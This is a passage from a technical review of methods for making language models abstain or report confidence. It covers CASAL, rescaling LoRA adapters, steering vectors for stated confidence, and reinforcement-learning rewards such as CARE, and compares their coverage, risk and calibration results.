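Yang and colleagues summarise the reduction in hallucination, meaning answers to unknown questions, as about 30–40%, but individual results vary more widely. The rate fell by 18 percentage points in the table above and by 51 points on PopQA, from 74.4% to 23.4%. When they trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, a set of questions about songs, films, cities and athletes, it fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of this last drop is uncertain because the 50.7% may be a copying error. That figure and the accuracy printed beside it are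 identical to those for TriviaQA's web questions, and the paper gives a different accuracy for EntityQA elsewhere.

In a separate comparison, CASAL did not generally increase refusals of known questions. The refusal rate went from 7.9% to 7.3% on TriviaQA, from 8.9% to 6.8% on EntityQA and from 18.2% to 19.9% on PopQA. With the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B, however, refusals of known questions about food rose from 13.9% to 25.4%, while the share of unknown food questions it answered fell from 72.4% to 33.3%.

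The scoring is crude because it counts a reply as a refusal if it contains one of a list of phrases, such as "do not have" or "difficult to". When asked about the religion of a Father Jean Bernard, the trained model sometimes said it had no information and then described a priest with a similar name. Such a reply can count as a refusal even if the description is false. Any answer to an unknown question without one of these phrases counts as a hallucination, even if it is right. This matters because a question can be labelled unknown even if the model answers it correctly in up to three of ten attempts.

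### The savings and their limits

CASAL needs little data. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the LoRA-based methods trained on 12,800, a twentyfold saving.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that CASAL takes about a thirtieth of the computation per token that LoRA does. It takes less because it runs only one layer during training, while LoRA training has to run every layer to produce an output and then trace the error back through them. CASAL trains more weights than LoRA does. By their count, it changes about 1% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, while a rank-8 adapter adds only about 0.3%.

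The thirtyfold saving in compute covers only the last stage of CASAL. It leaves out sampling ten answers per question, which the LoRA-based methods also need for their labels, and running the model through its first 16 layers to record the activations. By the same accounting, recording the activations takes more than ten times as much compute per token as one pass through the data in the final stage. The total saving is therefore smaller, though the final stage itself takes very little compute.

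CASAL trains the effect of a steering vector into the weights of one layer, so the model needs no extra step when it runs. A user can change the strength of an ordinary steering vector before every question, but CASAL's strength of 4 is fixed once the layer is trained. Making the model more or less cautious then requires computing new targets and training again, which usually takes two to five minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor. A LoRA adapter also learns from one set of labels or one penalty, but the user can still change its scale γ after training.

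## Can an adapter be turned up and down like a vector?

Users can apply a trained LoRA adapter at half or double strength by changing its scale γ, without more training. A small change in scale acts much like adding a steering vector. But the adapter shifts the model's confidence by a different amount on each question, so increasing γ can change how the questions rank by confidence, and coverage can rise before it falls. Researchers have scaled adapters for coding, audio questions and simulated household tasks. No published experiment appears to have scaled an adapter trained to abstain and plotted risk against coverage, so its behaviour must be inferred from these other cases.

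### What the scale changes

The adapted matrix is W' = W + γBA. If we absorb the scaling constant used in training into BA, γ = 0 gives the original model and γ = 1 the trained one. Values in between weaken the adapter, and values above 1 strengthen it. Each value of γ is a possible operating point with its own coverage and selective risk, but training optimised the adapter only at γ = 1.

At a single matrix, the adapter adds the input-dependent term γBAx to the output, much as steering adds a fixed vector, and the effect is exactly proportional to γ. After later layers, the effect is no longer proportional, because those layers are nonlinear and may have adapters of their own. Suppose six layers in a row each multiply a signal by 1 + 0.2γ. At γ = 0.1 the signal grows by a factor of 1.126, close to the 1.12 it would reach if the increase were proportional to γ. At γ = 1 the factor is 2.99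 instead of 2.2, and at γ = 3 it is 16.8 instead of 4.6.

### From a weight change to a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn this relationship into a recipe for making steering vectors out of adapters. Let h(x, γ) be the activation at some layer when the model reads x with the adapter at scale γ. Expanding it around γ = 0 gives

h(x, γ) = h(x, 0) + γ · g(x) + R

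where g(x) is the rate at which the activation changes as the adapter is switched on, and R is the error of treating that rate as constant. The error is bounded by

‖R‖ ≤ ½ · C · γ²

where C adds up, over the activation's components, the largest second derivative between 0 and γ. Halving γ therefore cuts the bound to a quarter or less.

The shift γ · g(x) still differs from one input to the next. To get a single vector, Kunda and colleagues average it over M prompts:

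v = (1/M) · Σ g(xₘ)

The average of the adapter's shifts has the smallest mean squared distance from the individual shifts of any fixed vector. This distance is provably at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the dataset and Q is the fastest rate at which the shift changes with the activation. If the adapter shifted every activation by the same vector, Q would be zero and the average would equal every individual shift.

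Turning γ down makes R small relative to the push, but the averaging error shrinks only in proportion to the push. A weak adapter is therefore close to a vector for each question, but the vector may differ between questions.

Where the vector is added also matters. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare small changes to weights and activations in an MLP sublayer, which expands its input into a wide set of features m and then multiplies them by a matrix W_d. To first order, changing the earlier matrices has the same form as shifting the sublayer's input. Changing W_d adds a term, (ΔW_d)m, that shifting the output can produce but shifting the input does not. They recommend adding the shift at the end of the whole layer, where it can also cover changes in attention. They caution that the equivalence may fail when the changes are large.

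### What the average discards

Suppose an activation has only two dimensions: m, the margin between answering and abstaining, and u, how unfamiliar the question looks. The matrix W leaves both unchanged. A rank-1 adapter with B = (−1, 0)ᵀ and A = (0, 1), scaled by γ, changes the margin to m − γu. For the four questions below, the shifts at γ = 1 are +2, +1, −3 and −4, so the average vector lowers every margin by 1.

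| Question (m, u) | Model's answer | Margin at γ = 0 | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 1 | With the average vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −2) | right | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| (0.5, −1) | right | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 3) | wrong | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | wrong | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Coverage** | | **75%** | **100%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Precision** | | **33%** | **50%** | **100%** | **0%** |

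The full adapter and the average vector both give 50% coverage, but the adapter releases the two right answers, while the vector releases the two wrong ones. Averaging removed u, which was the only thing that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The numbers are deliberately extreme, since real models are rarely most inclined to answer the questions they get wrong.

Coverage also goes from 75% up to 100% and then down to 50%, so strengthening an abstention adapter doesn't always reduce the number of answers. Beyond γ = 1 coverage stays at 50% because u then determines every decision, whereas a fixed vector would eventually make the model answer everything or nothing. Because the order of the margins changes with γ, each scale has its own risk–coverage curve, and an intermediate scale might rank questions better or worse than either end.

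Adila and colleagues compared fixed vectors with full fine-tuning on six reasoning benchmarks, using four models. They trained the vectors directly, one per layer, so the results include no linearisation error. The vectors' average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below that of full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters, which also act on the activations but whose effect varies with the input, were 0.9 to 2.8 points below. The adapters did better than the vectors in three of the four models, though they have slightly more weights.

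Kunda and colleagues tested vectors that they had computed from adapters. They trained rank-8 adapters to make models use heavy analogies, bullet points or archaic language, and had classifiers check how often the output showed the requested styles, alone and in combination:

| Model | Adapters in all layers | Average vectors in all layers | Average vectors in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% |
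| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

The vectors kept most of the adapters' effect in Qwen and about half or less in the other two models. In one layer, they still outperformed vectors built from differences of means, averaging 42.6% across the three models compared with 27.4%. Adding correction terms that reduce the second derivatives raised the average to 46.4%. These experiments only turned each style fully on or off, so they don't show what happens at intermediate scales.

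### How smooth is the path from off to on?

Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, tested intermediate scales with a relative of LoRA. Their adapter leaves the weights alone, reads the residual stream at a few layers and adds a low-rank correction back to it. They trained it on code with Qwen2.5 1.5B, then varied γ and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Scale γ | Adapters at six layers | Adapter at one layer |
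|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

Perplexity falls steadily as γ rises to 1, but not in proportion to γ, since about 90% of the improvement has already occurred at γ = 0.5. Past γ = 1, the six-layer version deteriorates much faster. Ekin and colleagues have no full explanation but suspect that the effect accumulates across layers, like the repeatedly multiplied signal in the example. They also say they are not claiming that an intermediate scale produces a separately useful behaviour.

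They present this control as something that adapters in weight space lack, but others have rescaled ordinary LoRA adapters after training. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026), on speech recognition, runs an adapter trained on preferences at a quarter of its strength to preserve the base model's fluency. Hu, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, tried a range of scales on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Their own γ is 4 at the trained strength, so the values below are divided by 4:

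| Model and reply format | Adapter off | Trained strength (γ = 1) | Best non-zero scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, free reasoning | 55.4% | 58.9% | 61.1% (γ = 0.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, structured reasoning | 54.4% | 58.9% | 58.9% (γ = 1) |
| MOSS-Audio, full answer | 66.0% | 58.2% | 67.0% (γ = 0.125) |
| MOSS-Audio, option label only | 67.7% | 60.4% | 67.5% (γ = 0.25) |

The best scale ranges from an eighth of the trained strength to full strength, so a scale that suits one model may not suit another. The best accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because Hu, Cao and Yang picked each scale on the same questions they used to report its accuracy.

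In *LatentSkill* (2026), a separate network writes LoRA adapters from descriptions of skills, and an agent uses them for household tasks in a text simulation. The agent succeeded at 43.6% of familiar tasks without an adapter and 74.3% with the adapter's strength, γ, set to 0.6. Doubling γ to 1.2 cut success to 22.9%, which is worse than using no adapter. Steering vectors have a limited range too. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that increasing a vector's strength makes the model show the behaviour more at first, then less.

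Some behaviours change in jumps. *M2A* (2026) blends the weights of an agent model and a reasoning model, which amounts to scaling the difference between them. With standard blending methods, the length of the model's reasoning often stayed near the agent's at low settings, then jumped almost to the maximum allowed. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports a less abrupt pattern, in which accuracy and length change slowly at first. Both papers blend whole models rather than LoRA adapters.

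Coverage could jump if many questions have similar margins. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions have margins between 1.0 and 1.2, and that an adapter lowers all of them by 2γ. The model answers all 60 until γ reaches 0.5, and abstains on all of them by γ = 0.6. The underlying probabilities change smoothly throughout, as would a measure like perplexity.

None of these measurements can replace measuring coverage. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, not whether it answers a question. Hu, Cao and Yang's scoring matches every reply to one of the options, so their coverage is 100% at every scale. With an abstention adapter, perplexity could change smoothly with γ while the model goes from answering most questions to answering few within a narrow range of γ.

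### Three ways to offer several thresholds

One adapter with a variable scale γ is the simplest way to serve users with different risk tolerances. However, training doesn't tie a scale such as γ = 0.5 to any particular confidence threshold, so the developer has to measure coverage and risk at each scale.

A developer could instead train several adapters, each with its own labels or penalty for wrong answers, but they might not end up at different operating points. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining and found that its coverage barely changed.

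Blending two adapters to reach a point between them is also risky. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) trained two LoRA adapters on the same commonsense reasoning task from different random starts. Mixing their parameters equally reduced accuracy to 39%, compared with 79% for adapters trained in a way that makes them easier to mix. Part of the problem may be that averaging the B and A matrices separately gives

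¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms multiply matrices that were not trained together. Averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ avoids these terms, but the result still needs testing.

The third design trains one model to take the desired risk level as an input. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, did this for harmful or otherwise poor responses, not for abstention. Their risk level is the share of worst responses that training concentrates on: at .2, the model learns to improve the average reward of its worst fifth. The model's adjustable weights are

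W(risk level) = W + m₁ΔW₁ + … + m₅ΔW₅

where a small network computes the five multipliers from the risk level. A LoRA scale moves the weights along a single line, while this design can follow a learned path through five directions.

Liu and colleagues trained mainly on Pythia-70M, a very small model, at risk levels .1, .3, .5, .7 and .9, and tested the levels in between. These are the safety scores of its worst responses on one benchmark, where higher is better:

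| Model | Level .2 | Level .4 | Level .6 | Level .8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model conditioned on the risk level | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model trained for each tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Best of five models trained for other levels | 8.48 | 8.72 | 9.06 | 9.16 |
| Blend of two neighbouring models' outputs | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| Single model trained for level .1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |

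The conditioned model nearly matched the specialised ones at levels it never saw in training. But the single model trained for level .1 did almost as well at every level, and the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs (about .2), so there was little need for an adjustable model on this benchmark. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the conditioned model had a clearer lead at level .8, scoring .90 against .79 for the model trained at .1, but the results varied even more between runs.

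One direction did not seem to be enough. Average scores on the safety benchmark fell by 7.6% with a single set of extra weights, which leaves the small network at most one scale to vary.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the nearest counterpart for abstention, puts the requested threshold in the prompt and scores the reply by that threshold. Liu and colleagues found that feeding the risk level into the weights controlled their model better than stating it in the prompt, so an abstention adapter might also work better if its threshold were fed into the weights.

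### Storage, speed and switching

A steering vector for a model of width 4,096 takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on two square matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 8.4 megabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. Five adapters for five thresholds would take 42 megabytes, which is still far less than the 16 gigabytes an 8-billion-parameter model takes. Ekin and colleagues kept seven of their residual-stream adapters in memory for 33 megabytes, compared with 21.6 gigabytes for seven full copies of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues' conditioned model had 1% more parameters than the original and took 8% longer to train than one model with a fixed risk level.

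The delay is small in every case. A vector adds one number to each dimension of the residual stream. Ekin and colleagues calculate that their adapter adds less than 0.2% to the model's computation per token, and that an unmerged LoRA adapter of equal size adds the same amount. Merging the LoRA adapter into the weights removes this extra computation.

Merging an adapter into the model makes its strength harder to change, though. While the adapter is separate, changing its strength means changing one number, and *Parametric Skills* (2026) notes that a program can add, remove or swap LoRA adapters without modifying the base model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of adjustment without retraining as part of what makes a method reversible. After merging, changing the scale means updating every adapted matrix, and all users of that copy get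 the same scale. A service whose users have different risk tolerances would therefore do better to keep the adapter separate. It should also avoid changing the scale of an adapter or vector mid-conversation unless it reprocesses the earlier text, because the model's stored intermediate results for that text would still reflect the old setting.

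## Can a vector or an adapter improve the score that an outer gate reads?

A steering vector or a LoRA adapter can be used to change the confidence a model reports, rather than whether it answers. The model then answers every question, and an outer gate uses the reported confidence to decide which answers to release. So far, steering has mainly brought reported confidence closer to actual accuracy. This makes a threshold easier to interpret, but doesn't by itself let the gate release more answers at the same risk. Training can also improve how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. The clearest gain comes from CARE, a reinforcement learning method that trains all of a model's weights. A small confidence-reporting adapter has done no better than an untrained score based on the probability the model assigns to its answer.

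### What a gate gains from each kind of improvement

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good gating. A gate uses only the order of the scores, so their values don't have to match the model's actual accuracy. And a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers tie, so a gate can only release all of them or none.

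Calibration matters most when a user has no labelled questions for choosing a threshold and must rely on the reported score without adjusting it. A developer with labelled questions can measure the risk at each threshold or recalibrate the score outside the model, so a lower calibration error alone is not evidence of a better gate.

AUROC measures ranking but can miss errors among the most confident answers, which are the ones a strict gate releases. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) compares two rankings of four answers, ordered from most to least confident. The first is right, wrong, wrong, right, and the second is wrong, right, right, wrong. Both have an AUROC of .5, but a gate that releases only the top answer would release a right answer with the first ranking and a wrong one with the second. The average selective risk over all four levels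 of coverage (the area under the risk–coverage curve) is 42% for the first and 58% for the second.

### Steering the stated number

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) built a vector that raises or lowers stated confidence. They asked a model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could answer a question, without answering it. They repeated this with 11 different notes in the prompt, chosen to produce a wide range of ratings. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation for ratings below 25 from the mean for ratings above 75, and averaged these differences over the questions. This cancels out topic and difficulty, because both means come from the same question, but it doesn't cancel out the notes, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to sound confident.

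These are the average ratings on trivia questions:

| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 48% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 56% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 61% | 68% |

A vector built only from maths problems also moved the ratings on trivia questions, although in Qwen only from 53% to 64% over the same range of strengths. A single strength can therefore correct a model that is too confident on average, but not one that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

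### Choosing a strength for each question

Miao and Ungar's adaptive method gives each question its own strength:

1. Train a linear probe to predict, from the activations at the end of a question, what share of 50 attempts the model will get right.
2. On validation questions, measure the average stated confidence at every strength from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.1.
3. For a new question, take the probe's prediction as the target. Find the strength that produces this confidence on average, and steer the model with it while it states its confidence.
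4. Repeat the rating 50 times and report the average.

Miao and Ungar had the model solve the problem in a separate run without steering, because steering confidence while the model also solved the problem made its answers worse. In Qwen, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to +.26 when the model only rated itself, but as low as −.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same run.

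On maths problems, the method brought stated confidence much closer to the actual success rate:

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Average gap per question before | Average gap per question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .149 | .037 | 20 points | 11 points |
| Mistral 7B | .351 | .033 | 40 points | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .360 | .107 | 37 points | 12 points |

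Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold reduction in calibration error, but their figures give reductions of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4 times. The last two columns show the gap between the model's stated confidence for a question and the share of attempts it got right. A smaller gap might reflect a better ranking, but lowering all of an overconfident model's ratings by the same amount would also shrink it. Without AUROC or risk at fixed coverage, the results show only that calibration improved.

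If the ranking did improve, the improvement probably came from the probe, and an outer gate could read the probe directly. Steering mixes the probe's estimate with the model's original rating, which helps only if that rating holds information the probe missed. Suppose the average unsteered rating is 60%, two questions start at 70% and 50%, and the probe predicts 40% for both. Both get the same steering strength, which lowers their ratings by about 20 points, so they end up near 50% and 30%. Miao and Ungar compare their method with token probabilities, unsteered ratings and a prompting method, but not with the probe alone. Steering makes more sense when a user will read the number in the model's reply than when only a gate will.

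### Subtracting overconfidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. In cases where a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence and traced the drop to individual attention heads and MLP sublayers.

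For each of the ten most important components, they computed the mean difference between its output after the model's own wrong answer and its output after the correct one. They then subtracted this vector, multiplied by a strength, while the model rated its answers. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA:

| Strength | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .570 | .495 |
| 0.3 | .338 | .287 |
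| 0.5 | .063 | .146 |
| 0.6 | .020 | .161 |
| 0.8 | .031 | .163 |

Calibration error was lowest at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6 in most of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where the error was still falling at 0.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a higher strength may disrupt other parts of the confidence computation. Another possibility is that the average vector fits individual questions only roughly and a higher strength magnifies the mismatch.

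The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it gives indirect evidence about ranking. Between strengths 0.5 and 0.6, the calibration error fell by two thirds but the Brier score got worse. The answers were the same at both strengths, so the ratings had probably become more alike and less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure that separation directly.

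Platt scaling, a simple way to recalibrate ratings outside the model, also had lower calibration error than the best steering strength in all four comparisons. It passes each rating through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters. Its error was .008 against .020 for Llama on PopQA, and .016 against .103 for Qwen2.5 3B on NQOpen, a set of questions from Google searches. Zhao and colleagues present their intervention as evidence about how the model produces its ratings, not as a replacement for recalibration.

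A further test shows why this direction is unlikely to improve a gate. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced answers like this one with the right answer ("politician"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). They measured the model's leaning towards high ratings as the average logit of high numbers minus that of low numbers. On average, this difference fell by 8.5 with the right answer, 7.7 with the plausible wrong one and 8.7 with the unrelated phrase. The components apparently respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is correct, so subtracting their contribution should lower the ratings of both right and wrong answers.

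Steering can also target the wording of an answer instead of a number. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction that governs how hesitant a model sounds. Steering along it reduced confident hallucinations by about 30% in relative terms. If a gate withholds hesitant answers, the effect on risk depends on how many right answers also become hesitant. Suppose a model confidently gives 300 right and 100 wrong answers, so its selective risk is 25%. If steering makes 30 of the wrong answers hesitant and all the right ones still sound confident, the risk falls to 19%. If 90 right answers also become hesitant, the risk stays at 25% and only coverage falls. The 30% figure therefore doesn't establish a gain in AUROC or in risk at fixed coverage.

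### Stated confidence and commitment

Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, which casts doubt on all these methods. Part of that difference is expected. If a model withdraws every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings predict withdrawal perfectly even if they are only noisy estimates of correctness. But noise can't easily explain why the ratings still predicted withdrawal after Kumaran removed what they share with answer probability.

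His steering experiment in Gemma 4 31B made the same separation inside the model. One vector, v, was the difference in mean activations between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. He built a second vector, u, in the same way from answer probability. The two overlapped, with a cosine similarity of .35 to .48 in the layers he steered, so adding v would also push the model along u. To prevent this, he subtracted the overlap:

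v⊥ = v − (v · û)û

Here û is u scaled to length one. Removing u's direction from v leaves a vector that is perpendicular to u and keeps only what is specific to stated confidence. If the cosine similarity between u and v is .4, this removes 16% of v's squared length. Kumaran used the same method to remove v's direction from u.

He then added each perpendicular vector while the model decided whether to show its answer or withdraw it. Pushing towards low stated confidence made the model withdraw more of its 200 test answers. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withdrew only about 15% without steering. The vector specific to answer probability also changed the decision. In Gemma 3 27B, the two original vectors had a cosine similarity of about .80, so Kumaran considered their perpendicular parts too hard to interpret and did not steer with them.

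This shows that a push specific to stated confidence can change how readily a model commits to its answers. The push may still be related to correctness, because v⊥ is perpendicular to only one measure of the evidence for an answer. Kumaran measured how often the steered model withdrew answers, not AUROC or selective risk, so the experiment didn't directly test whether the model kept its correct answers.

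The unsteered scores are more informative for an outer gate. Answer probability ranked answers better than verbal ratings did, as in the four-phase study, with AUROCs of .62 to .80 against .53 to .65 in the four non-reasoning models. When Kumaran combined the scores, the ratings added almost nothing to the prediction of correctness (their unique contribution was a median of 2% of the explained variation). Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its answers to one set of exam questions at exactly 100, so a gate could not use the ratings to rank most of those answers against each other. A gate for such a model should use answer probabilities if they are available. In reasoning models, however, stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven comparisons, probably because a single token's probability captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

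### Training an adapter to rate answers

Training on answers labelled correct or incorrect can tie stated confidence more closely to correctness than steering does. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters only to rate answers. They applied rank-8 adapters to all the model's linear layers and trained each for one pass over about 5,000 questions, with two candidate answers per question.

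The adapted model reads a question and a candidate answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 9. Its score is an average over the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

c = (0 · p₀ + 1 · p₁ + … + 9 · p₉) / 9

If the model gives 9 a probability of .5, 8 a probability of .3 and 5 a probability of .2, the average is 7.9 and the score is .88. Averaging also produces far fewer ties than taking the most likely digit.

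Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, which is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the score. With a score of .88, the loss is .13 if the answer is right and 2.1 if it is wrong. Over many answers that the model can't distinguish, the average loss is lowest when c equals the share that are right. The loss therefore rewards calibration, and also discrimination whenever the model can tell answers apart.

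Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether such an adapter keeps working as the underlying model learns more. They used saved versions, or checkpoints, from the pre-training of three open models. For the two Olmo 3 models, they trained on checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through and tested on those from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. These are the AUROCs on trivia questions at the later checkpoints:

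| Confidence score | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, no training | .884 | .897 | .903 |
| Adapter trained on earlier checkpoints | .880 | .834 | .860 |
| Adapter trained on the tested checkpoints | .890 | .901 | .898 |

Self-consistency here means searching for the model's ten most likely answers, grouping those with the same meaning and adding up the probabilities in the top group. The adapters clearly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which models at this stage of training can't do well when simply asked for a confidence score. But an adapter trained on earlier checkpoints never beat self-consistency in this test, and one trained on the tested checkpoints was only about equal to it. The adapter's practical advantage is that it can score an answer without searching for alternatives.

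### Does the adapter track new knowledge?

These AUROCs overstate how well an adapter follows changes in the model. Many questions are easy or hard at every checkpoint, so confidence scores can have a high AUROC without reflecting what the current checkpoint has learned. When Wang and colleagues reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence scores for later checkpoints' answers, the AUROCs were still about .83 to .84.

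They therefore compared pairs of checkpoints on questions that one got right and the other got wrong. A copied score can do no better than chance here, because it is the same for both answers. Adapters trained on earlier checkpoints had AUROCs of .748 for Olmo 3 7B and .806 for Marin, better than a rule that always picks the later checkpoint (.627 and .783). For Olmo 3 32B, the adapter did worse than the rule (.688 against .712). Adapters trained on the tested checkpoints reached .795 for Olmo 3 7B, .840 for Marin and .827 for Olmo 3 32B, so the earlier adapters had missed a lot of usable information.

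Adapters also transfer much better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. In one run with Olmo 3 7B, an adapter trained at 10% of pre-training had an AUROC of .870 on the finished model, close to the .885 of an adapter trained on that model. The finished model's adapter had an AUROC of only .671 at the 10% checkpoint, compared with .860 for the adapter trained there. Wang and colleagues suggest that internal features present early tend to persist, while later adapters rely on features that earlier checkpoints lack.

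An adapter may not transfer to later checkpoints. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter with correct labels at one checkpoint and random labels at the next. It generally remained accurate at the first and failed at the second, so one can't tell from a good AUROC on the current model whether an adapter will still work after an update. Training on several checkpoints at once helped, especially in Marin, where it raised the AUROC on later checkpoints from .783 to .834.

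### CARE: rewarding coverage at a chosen risk

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method, CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), rewards a model for confidence scores that let a gate release many answers within a risk tolerance. Their main comparison is RLCR, which combines a reward for right answers with a Brier score penalty and grades each answer on its own. CARE pools answers to different questions, 384 at a time in the maths experiments, and works as follows:

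1. Rank the pooled answers by stated confidence.
2. For each of seven risk tolerances from 0% to 25%, find the threshold τ* that releases the most answers without exceeding the tolerance.
3. Reward right answers above τ* and wrong answers below it, and penalise the reverse. The size of the reward or penalty is (c − τ*)².

The ten answers from the first section have scores from .95 down to .20. At a tolerance of 20%, the gate can release the top six, of which only the fourth is wrong, so τ* is .60. The fourth answer has a score of .80, so it gets −(.20)² = −.04. At a tolerance of 5%, the gate can release only the top three, and τ* rises to .85. The fourth answer is now below τ*, where a wrong answer belongs, so it gets +(.05)² = +.0025.

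On its own, this reward would not preserve the ranking among answers that are more likely right than wrong, or among those more likely wrong than right. If an answer has a chance q of being right, its expected reward is (2q − 1)(c − τ*)² when c is above the threshold τ* and −(2q − 1)(c − τ*)² when c is below it. With τ* fixed, the expected reward is highest at c = 1 when q is above one half and at c = 0 when q is below one half, so all the answers in each group would get the same score. CARE therefore adds two rewards, one for using sparsely filled parts of the confidence scale and one for giving scores that few other answers share. When the scores have to spread out, the total reward is highest if the answers most likely to be right get the highest scores.

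The experiments fit this account. On maths, CARE reached 42.4% coverage at 5% risk. Coverage fell to 16.3% without the coverage rewards and to 20.1% without the reward for using the whole scale. CARE also includes a small reward for matching the outcome, as RLCR does, but removing it lowered coverage only to 40.3%.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each cell gives RLCR's result first and CARE's second:

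| Training and test questions | Coverage at 5% risk | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, tested on maths | 0.8% → 42.4% | .678 → .837 | .087 → .125 |
| Maths, tested on other subjects | 4.9% → 15.9% | .615 → .673 | .257 → .221 |
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 34.7% → 74.7% | .788 → .807 | .019 → .080 |
| HotpotQA, tested on other sets | 12.3% → 23.6% | .677 → .714 | .274 → .274 |

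The calibration errors were measured after Rodriguez and Rohrbach recalibrated both methods' scores. CARE improved AUROC and coverage at fixed risk in every row, but its calibration was worse on the kind of questions it had trained on. Both models got 73.1% of the questions right in the first row, so the gain there came from ranking the answers better.

The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% makes the difference in ranking look larger than it is. RLCR's model mostly outputs round confidence scores such as 0.8 and 0.9, so many answers tie. If more than 5% of the answers with the top score are wrong, no threshold meets the 5% tolerance and coverage falls to zero. At a 30% tolerance, the two methods covered almost the same share of maths questions (91.2% and 91.4%). A separately trained classifier, which needs a second model, reached 33.6% coverage at 5% risk. All these figures use the best threshold found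 on the test questions, so they don't guarantee the same risk on new ones.

In CARE, Rodriguez and Rohrbach updated all the model's weights instead of training an adapter. Nothing in the reward rules out a LoRA adapter, but it's unclear whether one would achieve the same gain.

Rewards based on ranking also differ in how well they work. Luo and colleagues' method, RLSR, weights each answer by its rank. In a group of four, it subtracts 2.08 for a wrong answer ranked first and 0.25 for one ranked last, and adds the same amounts for right answers. Luo and colleagues report a better risk–coverage trade-off than RLCR. However, when Rodriguez and Rohrbach adapted RLSR's reward to their own maths training, it did slightly worse than RLCR. Its selective risk, averaged across coverage levels, was 21.7%, compared with 19.3% for RLCR and 12.5% for CARE. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suspect that ranks give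 a weaker training signal than distances from a threshold.

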